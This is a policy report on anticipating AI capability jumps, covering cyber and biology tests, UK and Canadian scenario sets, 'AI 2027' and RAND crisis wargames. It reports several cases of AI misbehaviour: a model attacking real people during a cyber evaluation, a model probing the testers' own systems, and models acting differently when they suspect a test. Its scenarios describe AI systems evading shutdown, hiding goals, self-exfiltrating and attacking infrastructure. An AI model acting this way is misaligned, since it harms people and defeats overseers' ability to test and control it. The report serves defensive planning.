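Planners can try to foresee such jumps by extending a trend, which would make preparation much easier if it worked. AISI, like METR, measures the length of task that a model can complete, which it calls the model's "time horizon". In November 2025 it estimated that time horizons for cyber tasks were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

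Those differences matter a great deal to planners. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. Reaching tasks of about eight and a half hours would take five doublings, or 40 months on the first estimate and just under two years on the second. By the spring of 2026, Mythos Preview was completing all six of AISI's tasks longer than eight hours on every attempt. Progress was far ahead of both estimates, although this calculation probably overstates the jump, because six tasks is a small sample and Sonnet 4.5 may not have been the best model at hacking when it was released.

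Progress on software tasks has been steadier. AISI calculates from METR's data that the length of software tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. Including Mythos Preview shortens the doubling time only to four months. The three-month figure that the Government Office for Science cites covers different dates and uses a lower threshold for success.

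Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into a single scale of general ability, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By its figures, the best score rose by about 14 points a year from September 2024. On 11 November 2026 its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had beaten that trend with a score of 174, five points above the previous record. At the old rate, a five-point gain would take about four months. Epoch later found that GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched Fable 5.2's score.

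In biology, expert judgement has done no better than trend lines. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, published a survey of 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 experienced forecasters. Most expected that AI would not match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting until 2030 or later. The institute then gave the test to OpenAI's o3 and found that the model, released in April 2025, had reached that level before the study came out.

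The experts thought the threshold mattered. Their median estimate of the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached the threshold. But they were badly wrong about when AI would reach it, an error that a test could correct in weeks.

Even people with privileged access to new models have been surprised. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected Zero Energy "to hold for a lot longer". Thesis9 notes that AISI repeatedly raised its forecasts during 2026.

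In all these misses, AI arrived earlier than forecast. Selection may explain part of this, because accurate forecasts rarely make the news, and METR's trend has held up fairly well. Trend lines seem useful for estimating how much models will improve in a few months, but they are much less useful for predicting when a particular dangerous ability will appear.

### A faster trend or a crossed threshold

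Steady progress can make a model dangerous suddenly. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, like The Last Ones, and a model has to get each one right. If it has a 90% chance of success at each step, it will complete the whole attack about 3% of the time. At 95%, that rises to 19%, and at 99%, to 72%. Real steps vary in difficulty and models can retry them, but the same effect occurs whenever success depends on a long chain of steps.

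AISI's results from April 2026 partly fit this pattern. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps of The Last Ones, which it did in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never finished. Tracking the number of steps completed would have given warning of the danger that a count of completed attacks would have missed.

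AISI's time horizons measure the pace of progress directly, and two models exceeded the existing trend. When AISI published the results, it could not tell whether this was a one-off or the start of a faster trend. The two models came from rival companies, and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports AISI's view that the gains were not limited to one model family. Sceptics used the same fact to argue that Anthropic had exaggerated how special Mythos was, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). They had a point about Anthropic's lead, but planners have more reason to worry when two companies reach a dangerous level at about the same time.

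The Zero Energy results make a real acceleration in hacking ability more likely than it looked in the spring, but they are not conclusive. AISI thinks GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more computing power or different instructions, so the jump from no successes to a perfect score may exaggerate the difference between the models. Most of METR's measurements on software tasks still fit a steady trend.

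Planners should respond differently to the two cases. If progress has sped up, every estimate of how long they have to prepare is too long. If a steady trend has crossed a dangerous threshold, their timetable may still be right, but they have misjudged how much ability an attack requires. They can guard against that mistake by tracking partial success, such as the average number of steps a model completes.

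### What the tests miss

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. Models increasingly suspect that they are being tested. In AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend, in 96% of cases.

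It is harmless for a model to suspect it is being tested if it behaves the same way regardless. Anthropic looked at the internal activity of Mythos 5.2 and found that awareness of being tested shaped a real choice in 43% of the transcripts it audited, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, posted on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic published little about how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or by how much.

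A small experiment suggests the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs in an environment built to tempt it, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. The same line barely affected the older Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work tentative, and the figures come from a single environment.

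Believing that a situation is a test can also make a model behave worse. During an AISI cyber evaluation in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the test by tampering with software they might use. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

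This is a bigger problem for tests of how a model chooses to behave than for tests of what it can do. A model cannot fake breaking into a network, so the problem does little to undermine the Zero Energy result. A failed attempt is harder to interpret, because a model that suspects a test might hold back. Testers also have to check that a success is genuine. A configuration mistake made one cyber evaluation impossible to solve, and a model attempting it ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own test systems.

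A model can also change after the test. AISI later received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, compared with three for the first version. With so few attempts, that difference could easily be luck. But the newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment that no model had finished before. A government that tests only one version could miss such a change.

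Some of the most capable systems may never reach government testers. Companies often use their best models internally before, or instead of, releasing them. *After Mythos*, a memo by Rosen and Covino for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, points out that testing of these models is voluntary and uneven. Existing agreements with CAISI appear to cover only models that companies plan to release. An internal model could still escape, a spy could steal it, or an employee could misuse it.

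Foreign models create a different gap. British and American testers can download a Chinese open-weight model as soon as its developer publishes it, but so can everyone else. The testers cannot examine a closed Chinese model before its launch unless the developer agrees. Rosen and Covino estimate that China is seven to eight months behind the American frontier. They want intelligence agencies to track foreign computing power, research and the movement of skilled staff.

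Many tests measure knowledge rather than the ability to carry out an attack. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) cites a study in which frontier models outperformed 94% of expert virologists, but cautions that the study did not measure weaponisation. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon still has to obtain materials, do delicate laboratory work and avoid detection. A model with a high score could remove the main obstacle for some groups and make little difference to others.

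Cyberattacks happen often enough that warnings can be compared with events. AISI reported the Mythos Preview results in April 2026, and in June the Five Eyes alliance warned that frontier AI could transform cyber operations within months. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates in September, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. In November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

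That looks like about five months' useful warning, but the attacks were not the kind that AISI's hardest tests measure. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports the NCSC's finding that attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses. Their tools gave them no ability that a typical attacker lacked, but cheap open models and ready-made hacking software let them work faster and more persistently. The tests gave a reasonable signal that AI would make hacking worse, though an organisation that prepared only for brilliant new attacks would have prepared for the wrong kind of attack.

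### Getting warnings to the people who need them

A test result can be hard to interpret without intelligence about attackers. Suppose a company finds that its model can help with one difficult stage of growing a virus. The danger depends partly on whether any hostile group is stuck at that stage. Intelligence analysts may know, but they may not be allowed to tell the company, and the company may not want to tell them what its model can do.

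To bring the two kinds of knowledge together, Hersman proposes an AI threat fusion centre, an office where several organisations pool what they know about a threat. Hersman argues that arrangements designed for cyberattacks will not be enough for biological attacks. Companies and agencies already have ways to share information about cyberattacks, which are frequent. Biological attacks are rare, the intelligence about them is highly sensitive, and the AI industry and government have no established channel between them.

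Rosen and Covino would give the job to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the American intelligence agencies. ODNI would supply the classified intelligence, while CAISI would gather reports from companies and outside testers. ODNI would then warn the agencies that defend government networks, and send industry versions of the warnings that companies are allowed to read. Rosen and Covino also want a list, published or classified, of signs that a dangerous threshold is near, with responses agreed in advance.

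CNAS, which wants CAISI to lead, is more concerned with getting information out of companies. It wants Congress to protect employees who report dangers, and the White House science office to plan for compulsory testing and information sharing in case voluntary cooperation fails. It also wants AI companies to join a body, proposed in the government's AI Action Plan, through which organisations would exchange warnings about security threats.

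The main disagreement is over who should be at the centre. ODNI has the intelligence, but companies may hesitate to share information with spy agencies, and much of what those agencies know is classified. CAISI has the technical staff and the relationships with developers, but it is small and has no legal power to compel them. Rosen and Covino's division of labour makes sense because neither body can do the other's job. It still relies on companies agreeing to take part, so CNAS's fallback plan would be a useful addition. Rosen and Covino also ask for at least $84 million a year for CAISI, which would struggle to do its part without the money.

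Secrecy will slow any of these arrangements. A warning that names a group and the step it is stuck on could expose the source of the intelligence, but without those details it may be too vague for an engineer to use. Giving security clearances to a few people at each company would help, although they could not tell most of their colleagues why a safeguard had to change.

Distrust may be harder to fix. Hersman writes that it grew after the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for over two weeks in June 2026. A company that reports an alarming result early now has reason to fear losing a product, and a rival that tests less carefully avoids that risk because it has nothing to report.

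Aviation offers one way to reduce that fear. American pilots can report safety problems, including their own mistakes, in confidence to NASA, which cannot punish them, rather than to the regulator, which could suspend their licences. CAISI could take confidential reports from AI companies in a similar way, but a warning about an imminent attack would have to reach agencies that can act on it. Companies would want to know beforehand which findings CAISI would keep confidential and which it would pass on.

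## Writing scenarios and testing policies against them

Tests can only measure models that already exist, but a department planning for 2030 also has to think about models that nobody has trained yet, who will control them and how widely people will use them. Scenarios are the usual tool for this. The Government Office for Science published *AI Scenarios 2030* in June 2026 and hopes that every British department will work from the same set. The office also explains how it made the scenarios, so outsiders can judge the method as well as the scenarios themselves.

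### From 32 combinations to five stories

The method comes from an earlier set, the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025). The office wrote the scenarios quickly to inform the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, with help from more than 70 experts in universities, companies and government.

The team listed 27 uncertain factors, such as whether AI systems would learn to improve themselves and how much global conflict there would be. It grouped them into five critical uncertainties, which are factors that greatly affect the outcome and cannot be predicted. The five were how capable AI would become, who would have access to it, how safe it would be, how much people would use it and how far countries would cooperate.

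The team then wrote two extreme outcomes for each uncertainty. For access, a few big technology companies control the best systems at one extreme, and start-ups and open-source developers compete with them at the other. The office admitted that this was "unrealistically binary", but it limited the possibilities to 32 combinations, with two outcomes for each of five uncertainties.

To narrow down the 32 combinations, the team checked whether each pair of outcomes could be true in the same world. There are 40 such pairs, and ruling one out removes eight combinations. For example, if the experts decided that low capability could not go with high use, every combination containing both would be dropped. Thirteen combinations survived, and the experts voted for the five that seemed most diverse and interesting. The office then wrote a full story for each, restoring the nuance that the either/or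 outcomes had left out.

This procedure forces people to consider combinations they would not have thought of, but it is only as good as the experts' judgement of what fits together. The experts also voted for variety, so the five scenarios they chose are not the five most likely futures.

For the 2026 edition, the office kept the same uncertainties but separated job losses from adoption, because people could use AI heavily without losing their jobs to it. This made six uncertainties, each scored from 1 to 5. The ends of the scale mark what is plausible by 2030, so a score of 1 for capability still means systems much more capable than those of mid-2026. The scores allow 15,625 combinations, and the office describes no new round of elimination or voting. It rewrote the earlier stories using new evidence, added one with new themes and had outside experts review the result. At least four of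 those experts, including Shane Legg of Google DeepMind, had also advised on the first edition, so anything they overlooked then could have been missed again.

### Five versions of 2030

The scores below come from the scenarios themselves. A high score for security is good, while a high score for labour displacement means AI has replaced many workers.

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
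|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

In **Slow Burn**, progress slows after 2028 because developers run short of computing power and good data. AI writes nearly all software and beats experts at cybersecurity, but skilled people remain better at strategy and open-ended work. Cyberattacks are common, but defenders mostly keep up because AI also helps them find and fix flaws.

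**Open Frontier** has the same level of AI capability as Slow Burn but is much more dangerous. Conflict disrupts the supply of chips, and businesses switch to open-weight models that need less computing power. Chinese systems become standard outside the United States and Europe. Criminals and hostile states run cyber campaigns lasting weeks, and operators occasionally lose control of systems that then gather resources and evade shutdown. A defence planner could not tell from capability alone which of the two scenarios was coming.

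In **Augmented Growth**, AI can do most of what a remote office worker does, but people still supervise most tasks and many new jobs appear. Dangerous incidents have pushed allies into agreeing safety standards. In **Transformation Economy**, AI reaches the same capability in 2029, but the result is worse for Britain. Two American companies hold nearly the whole market, employers replace staff on a large scale, only half of those workers find new jobs, and most of the profits go abroad.

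In **Take-Off**, AI automates its own development and the United States controls the best systems, with China close behind. The leading system has picked up hidden goals during training and now runs critical services. A leaked memo suggests it tried to copy itself to an outside server, but its operators are in a race with China and dismiss the concern.

None of the scenarios includes a new policy from the British government. If a scenario already contained a new AI law, officials could not use it to see what difference their own law would make. The office concedes that Britain will in fact act before 2030, so each scenario is probably bleaker than a real future of that kind would be. Augmented Growth is a slight exception, because the allies that agree safety standards in it include the Five Eyes countries, one of which is Britain.

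The office gives no probabilities either. It argues that more data and calculation cannot remove this kind of uncertainty, and that the real future will mix elements of several scenarios. Percentages would also be awkward because the probabilities of overlapping scenarios need not add up to 100%.

### What had gone out of date by 2026

An annex to the 2026 edition compares the new scenarios with the old ones. The most cautious scenario of 2023, "AI Disappoints", became "Slow Burn" because the office no longer thought AI was likely to disappoint conclusively. The old scenario included a financial "AI bust" in 2025, but the largest technology companies more than doubled their capital spending between 2023 and 2025. It also described AI in 2030 as still struggling with multi-step tasks and usually needing close supervision, but by February 2026 models could already complete some software tasks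 that take a skilled person 12 hours.

In the new edition, "AI Wild West" became Open Frontier, and its capability score fell from 3 to 1. The score fell because the office was now using the story to represent a slowdown and the bottom of the scale had moved up, not because the office had become more pessimistic about the technology. Comparing scores across editions therefore requires care. Scores within the new edition also need checking, because Slow Burn has 2 for access in the annex but 3 in the scenario.

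"AI Disrupts the Workforce" became Transformation Economy, and its adoption score rose from 3 to 5, since AI could hardly displace workers on that scale unless most firms used it. The largest change was to the scenarios with the most advanced AI. In 2023 the office had two of these, with safety scores of 1 and 4. It merged them into Take-Off, with a safety score of 1, and filled the vacant place with Augmented Growth, which made the set less gloomy.

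A fair objection is that the new scenarios are still too gradual. Most of the abrupt changes come in 2028 or 2029, so a reader may conclude that little will happen before then. In the two middle scenarios, where progress "continues", AI by 2030 can complete tasks that would take an experienced person a month or longer. However, the length of software tasks that models can complete had been doubling roughly every three months. At that pace, it would grow from 12 hours to a working month of 160 hours by about January 2027. Even if each doubling took seven months, a figure the office cites for a wider range of work, models would reach 160 hours in the spring of 2028.

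The office says in its defence that it did not want to extrapolate from one benchmark of tidy, checkable work. That is reasonable for office work in general, but less convincing for hacking, where progress has been at least as fast and an attacker can often tolerate failing half the time.

The office also recommends a separate exercise on shocks, in which teams ask how failed policies, stalled trends and unexpected events would change the scenarios. In one of its examples, safety checks might fail because testers cannot examine a very general system in every possible use. This exercise answers the objection if teams do it, but a busy team could easily treat it as optional. Teams could build a jump into the main test by planning for Slow Burn and switching to Take-Off halfway through. The office itself warns that a long slowdown could leave institutions unprepared for a sudden breakthrough.

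### A testing law in five futures

The 2025 edition includes a worksheet for stress-testing, or checking how a policy would perform in each scenario. Officials use it to ask what would make the policy easier or harder to deliver, whether it would look like a success in 2030, who would gain or lose, and what the government should change now.

Suppose Parliament passes a law in 2027 to replace today's voluntary arrangements. Developers must give every frontier model to AISI six weeks before releasing it in Britain, and ministers can block the release if the institute finds a serious danger. The aim is to prevent the public release of models that could enable a major cyberattack, a biological attack or a loss of control.

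In the Slow Burn scenario, the law works fairly well. Developers concentrate on building products from existing models, so AISI has time to test the new ones properly. But many of the remaining problems start after release, when companies connect models to email and internal files. Agents delete documents by mistake or follow instructions an attacker has planted. A test of the model alone would miss these failures, so the law should require another test when a developer gives a model important new tools or powers. The cost of retesting would be hardest on small developers.

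In Open Frontier, the law fails because a foreign developer can publish a model's weights without asking the British government, and anyone in Britain can download them. The law puts law-abiding British developers six weeks behind their competitors without hindering criminals. Ministers could stop British companies from hosting untested models, but that would not affect a gang using its own computers. It would help more if AISI tested important open models on the day they appeared and warned the organisations at risk.

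The law works best in the Augmented Growth scenario. Britain and its allies share safety standards in this scenario, so they could accept one another's test results, and developers would not have to repeat the tests in every country. But some countries only pretend to comply, and a British law can do little about them. Critics might also say that the international standards had made the law unnecessary.

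In the Transformation Economy scenario, testing is easy but enforcement is hard. AISI has only two leading companies to deal with, and their models generally behave as intended. But if a model failed its tests, blocking it would hold back British firms that depend on it, and the company might respond by leaving Britain out of its next launch. The law would also allow models that go on to put large numbers of people out of work. Voters might call the law a failure for this, even though it was never meant to prevent job losses.

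The law does the most harm in Take-Off. Britain gets access to the leading system months after the US government does, and the public waits months longer. By the time the law applies, the system may already run critical services. It is also skilled at deception, so it would probably pass the test. A certificate from AISI would then encourage more organisations to trust it.

Officials can then look for additions that help in several scenarios. The judgements below are rough, and another team might reasonably change some of them.

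| Addition to the law | Slow Burn | Open Frontier | Augmented Growth | Transformation Economy | Take-Off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies report serious AI incidents | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps a little |
| AISI retests models after release and tests open ones on publication | Helps | Helps | Helps a little | Helps | Hardly helps |
| Essential services can run without AI | Helps a little | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps |
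| Britain and the US agree on early access for testers | Helps a little | Hardly helps | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| Testing starts before a developer uses a model internally | Hardly helps | Hardly helps | Helps a little | Helps a little | Helps |

Incident reports are less useful in the Take-Off scenario because the system hides its behaviour and its failures look unrelated, though an office that collected all the reports might notice a pattern. Britain could introduce the top three measures on its own. The other two need the cooperation of American companies or the American government, so officials would have to start negotiating long before they knew which scenario would occur.

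### Setting a budget without probabilities

A minister who funded the measures that help in the most columns of that table would be wrongly treating all five scenarios as equally likely and equally harmful. Testing before internal use clearly helps in only one scenario, but in that scenario people may lose control of the world's most powerful system.

People still make judgements about likelihood when scenarios come without probabilities. When the Department of Health and Social Care adapted the scenarios, it assumed that AI would be highly capable and used only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. It reasoned that the health service needed to work out how to use and govern advanced AI. This saved effort, but it in effect set the chance of a slowdown to zero. The department also dropped Open Frontier, where powerful hacking tools spread most widely, although a hospital's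 cyber team would have good reason to study it.

*The Rise of the Futurists* (Montgomery and Nelson, 2020), a report for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, warns against using fictional scenarios to predict the effects of AI. Its authors particularly worry about officials who stop asking what is probable and ask only what is possible. Almost anything is possible, so a finance ministry cannot use that question to decide where to spend its next £50 million. Montgomery and Nelson acknowledge that people also make characteristic mistakes when they reason with probabilities.

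Defenders of scenarios rightly say that no one has a sound basis for giving Take-Off a 7% chance rather than a 12% chance, and that a made-up number can look more authoritative than an admission of ignorance. But a budget rarely needs that much precision. As with the hospital attack that two assessors rated tenfold apart, officials need only agree that the chance is high enough to justify the cost. If early access and internal testing would cost £50 million and prevent £5 billion of damage in Take-Off, they are worth funding once Take-Off is more than 1% likely, even if they help in no other scenario. Officials still have to estimate the damage and how much of it these measures would prevent, and both estimates would be very uncertain.

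Governments can also pair scenario exercises with specific, quantified projections, as the Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* urges. For Open Frontier, forecasters could estimate the chance that open-weight models will be less than two months behind closed ones at the end of 2028. This question is narrower than whether the whole scenario will come true, and officials could eventually check the answer. Officials should update such estimates often, because experts have badly misjudged when some AI abilities would arrive.

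### Canada's extreme scenarios

Canada designed its scenarios for a narrower purpose. On 26 March 2025 the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, held a one-day workshop in Ottawa with the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank. About 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives took part.

As Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, explain, the organisers used three variables. They had five possible paths for AI capability, from a stall to exponential growth. People either could or could not control the systems reliably, and the leading developers could be many, two or one. That gives 5 × 2 × 3 = 30 combinations. The organisers chose five themselves and deliberately favoured extreme cases, because governments tend to neglect them:

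- **AI Stall:** AI barely improves, but its use spreads quickly.
- **Precarious Precipice:** AI is very capable and seems to be one breakthrough away from matching people at everything.
- **Hypercompetition:** two or more companies or states control superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability at most or all mental tasks.
- **Hyperpower:** a single company or state controls it.
- **Rogue ASI** (artificial superintelligence): nobody controls it.

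The Canadian set fills a gap in the British one, where the only scenario with the highest capability score also has the lowest security score. British officials therefore cannot use the British set to explore what happens if superintelligence is controlled by owners who use it to do harm. Cass-Beggs and da Mota think reliable control is very unlikely on such a short timescale, but they include the possibility because some companies and governments are counting on it. But three of the five Canadian scenarios involve superintelligence by 2030, which makes the set a poor guide for a department that runs schools or pays pensions.

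The discussions also revealed assumptions that participants might not have written in a policy paper. The group considering a superintelligence under Chinese control could find no benefits in it, and some members were reassured that the United States was Canada's ally. The group considering an American superintelligence thought the main risk was nuclear confrontation, perhaps because a rival would strike before it fell too far behind. An ally's lead could therefore endanger Canada even if the ally remained friendly.

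Cass-Beggs and da Mota divide the possible responses into "no regrets" actions, such as stronger cyber defences and better incident monitoring, which would be useful in most or all futures, and "necessary bets", such as an emergency "kill switch" for superintelligence, which matter mainly in one. Governments would normally fund the no-regrets actions and hold the bets in reserve. But Cass-Beggs and da Mota want work on both to begin as soon as possible, because a sudden advance could leave no time to prepare. They argue that even a 5% chance of human-level AI or superintelligence within five years would make it irresponsible to have no plan.

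The argument makes a persuasive case for having a plan, but it does not show how much to spend on one. Cass-Beggs and da Mota call the cost of acting now "relatively modest" without estimating it. Some of the bets also conflict. The response to AI Stall includes removing regulations that slow the adoption of AI, while the response to Precarious Precipice includes international limits on adoption if people are losing their place in decision-making. A government could prepare for both but could not carry out both in full, so it would have to decide in advance what evidence would make it choose one over the other.

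### "AI 2027" and the power of a good story

"AI 2027", which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, tells a single story with dates attached. A fictional American company uses AI to speed up its own research, China tries to catch up, and AI systems far surpass people by the end of 2027. The story then splits into two endings, one in which the developers slow down and keep control and one in which AI kills almost everyone.

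Dates, which the British scenarios mostly lack, let officials compare a scenario with events every few months and see whether the world is ahead of it or behind. They also let officials check whether their defences would be ready in time. For example, a plan that depends on a secure data centre fails if the centre takes four years to build and the crisis in the scenario comes after two.

Adding detail to a scenario is risky because it makes the scenario more convincing but less likely. In a study published in 1983, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional analysts to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then break down. The second group gave higher estimates, although two events together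 can never be more likely than one of them alone. The invasion gave a reason for the break, which made it easier to picture. A scenario with ten steps, each 80% likely if the previous ones have happened, has only about an 11% chance of coming true in full.

The Government Office for Science saw signs of a related effect when it showed its 2023 scenarios to 32 members of the public, who found the risks easier to imagine than the benefits. The office thought this was partly because it had designed the scenarios to bring out problems, although the participants had also been more worried than excited before reading them.

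The critic Gary Marcus considers "AI 2027" a work of fiction that too many people took seriously. In a post titled *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, he reports that Vice President Vance had mentioned the story and that one of its creators later pushed the date back. Marcus also says that a White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, was annoyed at having been misled. *The methodological limits of the AI 2027 forecast*, a blog essay, criticises the work for looking like a data-driven forecast without the probabilities that a serious forecast needs.

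These criticisms weaken "AI 2027" more as a prediction than as a planning tool. Its sequence of events could still be right even if it is delayed, and some AI abilities have arrived earlier than experts expected. But Krishnan's reaction shows how a scenario with specific dates can backfire in government. Officials who prepare because they believe in the date may stop preparing when it slips.

A vivid scenario can also keep leaders from ignoring a warning. The Defense Science Board found that leaders often had a warning but ignored it because it looked like hundreds of others. The Government Office for Science asks readers to suspend disbelief while they work through a scenario, and it offers five contrasting ones so that no single story dominates their thinking. But the five may be less independent of other groups' work than they look. The Centre for Future Generations wrote its AI scenarios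 after informal exchanges with the "AI 2027" team and regular meetings where researchers criticised one another's drafts. Hamish Hobbs, who reviewed the British scenarios, co-wrote a similar study for the OECD. Such exchanges catch mistakes, but they can also lead separate teams towards the same few stories.

Planners can benefit from a dated narrative without relying on its dates. They can write down the order of events, test their plan against it, and then repeat the test with every date a year earlier and again with every date three years later. If a defence works only on the original timetable, it depends on a forecast, and the people responsible for it should know that before they fund it.

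## Rehearsing decisions in tabletop exercises

In a tabletop exercise, officials each play a role in a scenario and must choose a response as a group before the session ends. When they only read a scenario, they can agree that it is worrying without deciding anything. Borchers (2026), in *Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises*, describes the usual form, in which small groups work through a complex problem against the clock and all respond to the same prompts. These exercises are much simpler to run than a cyber range and suit people in less technical jobs, including most ministers.

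Much of the published evidence on AI crises comes from RAND, an American research organisation that has run wargames since the Cold War. Its "Day After AGI" series puts players in a government that has just learned of a crisis involving very capable AI. In about October 2025 Girven, who works on the series, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 hours of players' time, or about 13 players for each two-hour session. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* page now puts the number of runs in the hundreds. RAND publishes its findings scenario by scenario in reports under the main title *Infinite Potential*, three of which cover Robot Insurgency, Two Moonshots and Viral Uplift.

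### How a session works

The designers write a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. Players have to assume that, apart from the events in the story, the world is much as it is today, with the same politics and weak points, so they cannot rely on a treaty or a defence that does not exist yet.

Ten to 16 people take part, and they need no preparation. They usually play the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level officials who meet within the National Security Council to agree on advice for the president. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and chairs the meeting. Someone playing the Treasury Secretary represents the Treasury's interests but does not have to imitate the real Secretary.

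In the first turn, an expert briefs the players using intelligence reports and public information. The players ask questions, discuss what the country's goals should be, consider options drawn up by their imaginary staffs, and recommend a course to the President. The situation then changes, usually for the worse. The players get another briefing, advise the President again and look back at their first recommendation. Some groups finish by working backwards from the crisis to find measures that could have prevented it.

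A notetaker records the judgements on which the advice depended, and the capabilities and playbooks (ready-made plans) that players wanted but did not have. RAND analysts then compare the notes from several runs. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) expect American policy on advanced AI to develop mainly through crises, because the technology's effects are too uncertain for the government to deal with most of them in advance. They use the games to find out what officials would need in a crisis.

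RAND's two-hour format leaves less than an hour for each turn, including the briefing, while real principals could meet repeatedly and have lawyers check what was legal. The short format makes it easier to recruit busy people and to repeat a crisis with many different groups, but participants' advice is closer to a first reaction than to a considered policy.

### One attack and three possible culprits

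RAND ran the Robot Insurgency exercise four times over two months beginning in spring 2025, with 50 players in total. In the first turn, a cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power networks across the United States. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. An intelligence assessment reports similar attacks around the world, and nobody knows who is responsible.

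All four groups tried to work out who had done it, because their advice depended on the answer.

| If the attacker is | Players' advice | China's part in it |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move first to stop China acting elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable partner |
| An AI agent that nobody controls | Lock down networks quickly, before the agent spreads | Essential partner |

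The President could not do all of this at once. A rapid mobilisation against China would make close cooperation with it very difficult. Waiting for certainty was also risky because the players feared more attacks. This fear pushed them towards aggressive action, even if it caused disruption.

The players therefore looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible. They proposed stronger defences for critical infrastructure and military communications, cutting off data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. All four groups also wanted to switch off the machines most at risk, but they did not know which those were, or whether the government could organise a shutdown with the companies that made and ran them. They fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors, which was too broad for deciding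 what to switch off first.

The second turn takes place a week later. The government now has confirmation that AI agents carried out the attack by themselves. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking over factories, and they have not communicated with anyone.

All four groups now called international cooperation vital, including with China, and wanted a private channel to Beijing that officials had set up before the crisis. But players also asked for ways to deter China and other states from exploiting the chaos. Every group wanted to attack the agents, but none knew how best to do it. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. Two groups discussed what to ask of the public. Some players wanted civilians to destroy machines that might be dangerous, while others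 feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed to recover.

Every group's plan for the second turn relied on close coordination with companies, allies and civil society. Only one group pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised the telephone and internet networks the coordination depended on. A government that had run the exercise just once could easily have missed this.

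Players in this scenario, the most extreme in the series, said that a fully developed attack might be almost impossible to stop, so the important work would have to happen beforehand. Much of what they asked for was fairly general, such as secure communications and backup systems for finance, food and health care, and would also help after an ordinary cyberattack.

### What players could not agree on

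In other games, the disagreements reveal more than the recommendations. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of the game Two Moonshots. In the first turn, American intelligence reports that China's Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company says it has crossed a threshold that amounts to AGI and asks the government for direct support.

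Players had to judge whether either claim was believable. They also disagreed about which danger was worse: some worried most about falling behind China and wanted to slow Chinese progress or speed up America's, while players more worried about the technology itself were willing to trade some of America's advantage for an understanding with China. Players' definitions of AGI affected how much time they thought they had. Some believed whoever built it first would gain a decisive advantage, and wanted to act so fast that the government would have to bypass its normal procedures.

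Better intelligence could settle part of this dispute, such as whether China had enough chips to meet its deadline. But how much risk of an uncontrolled AI to accept to stay ahead of China is partly a question of values, which ministers can debate now, while they have more than an hour to do it.

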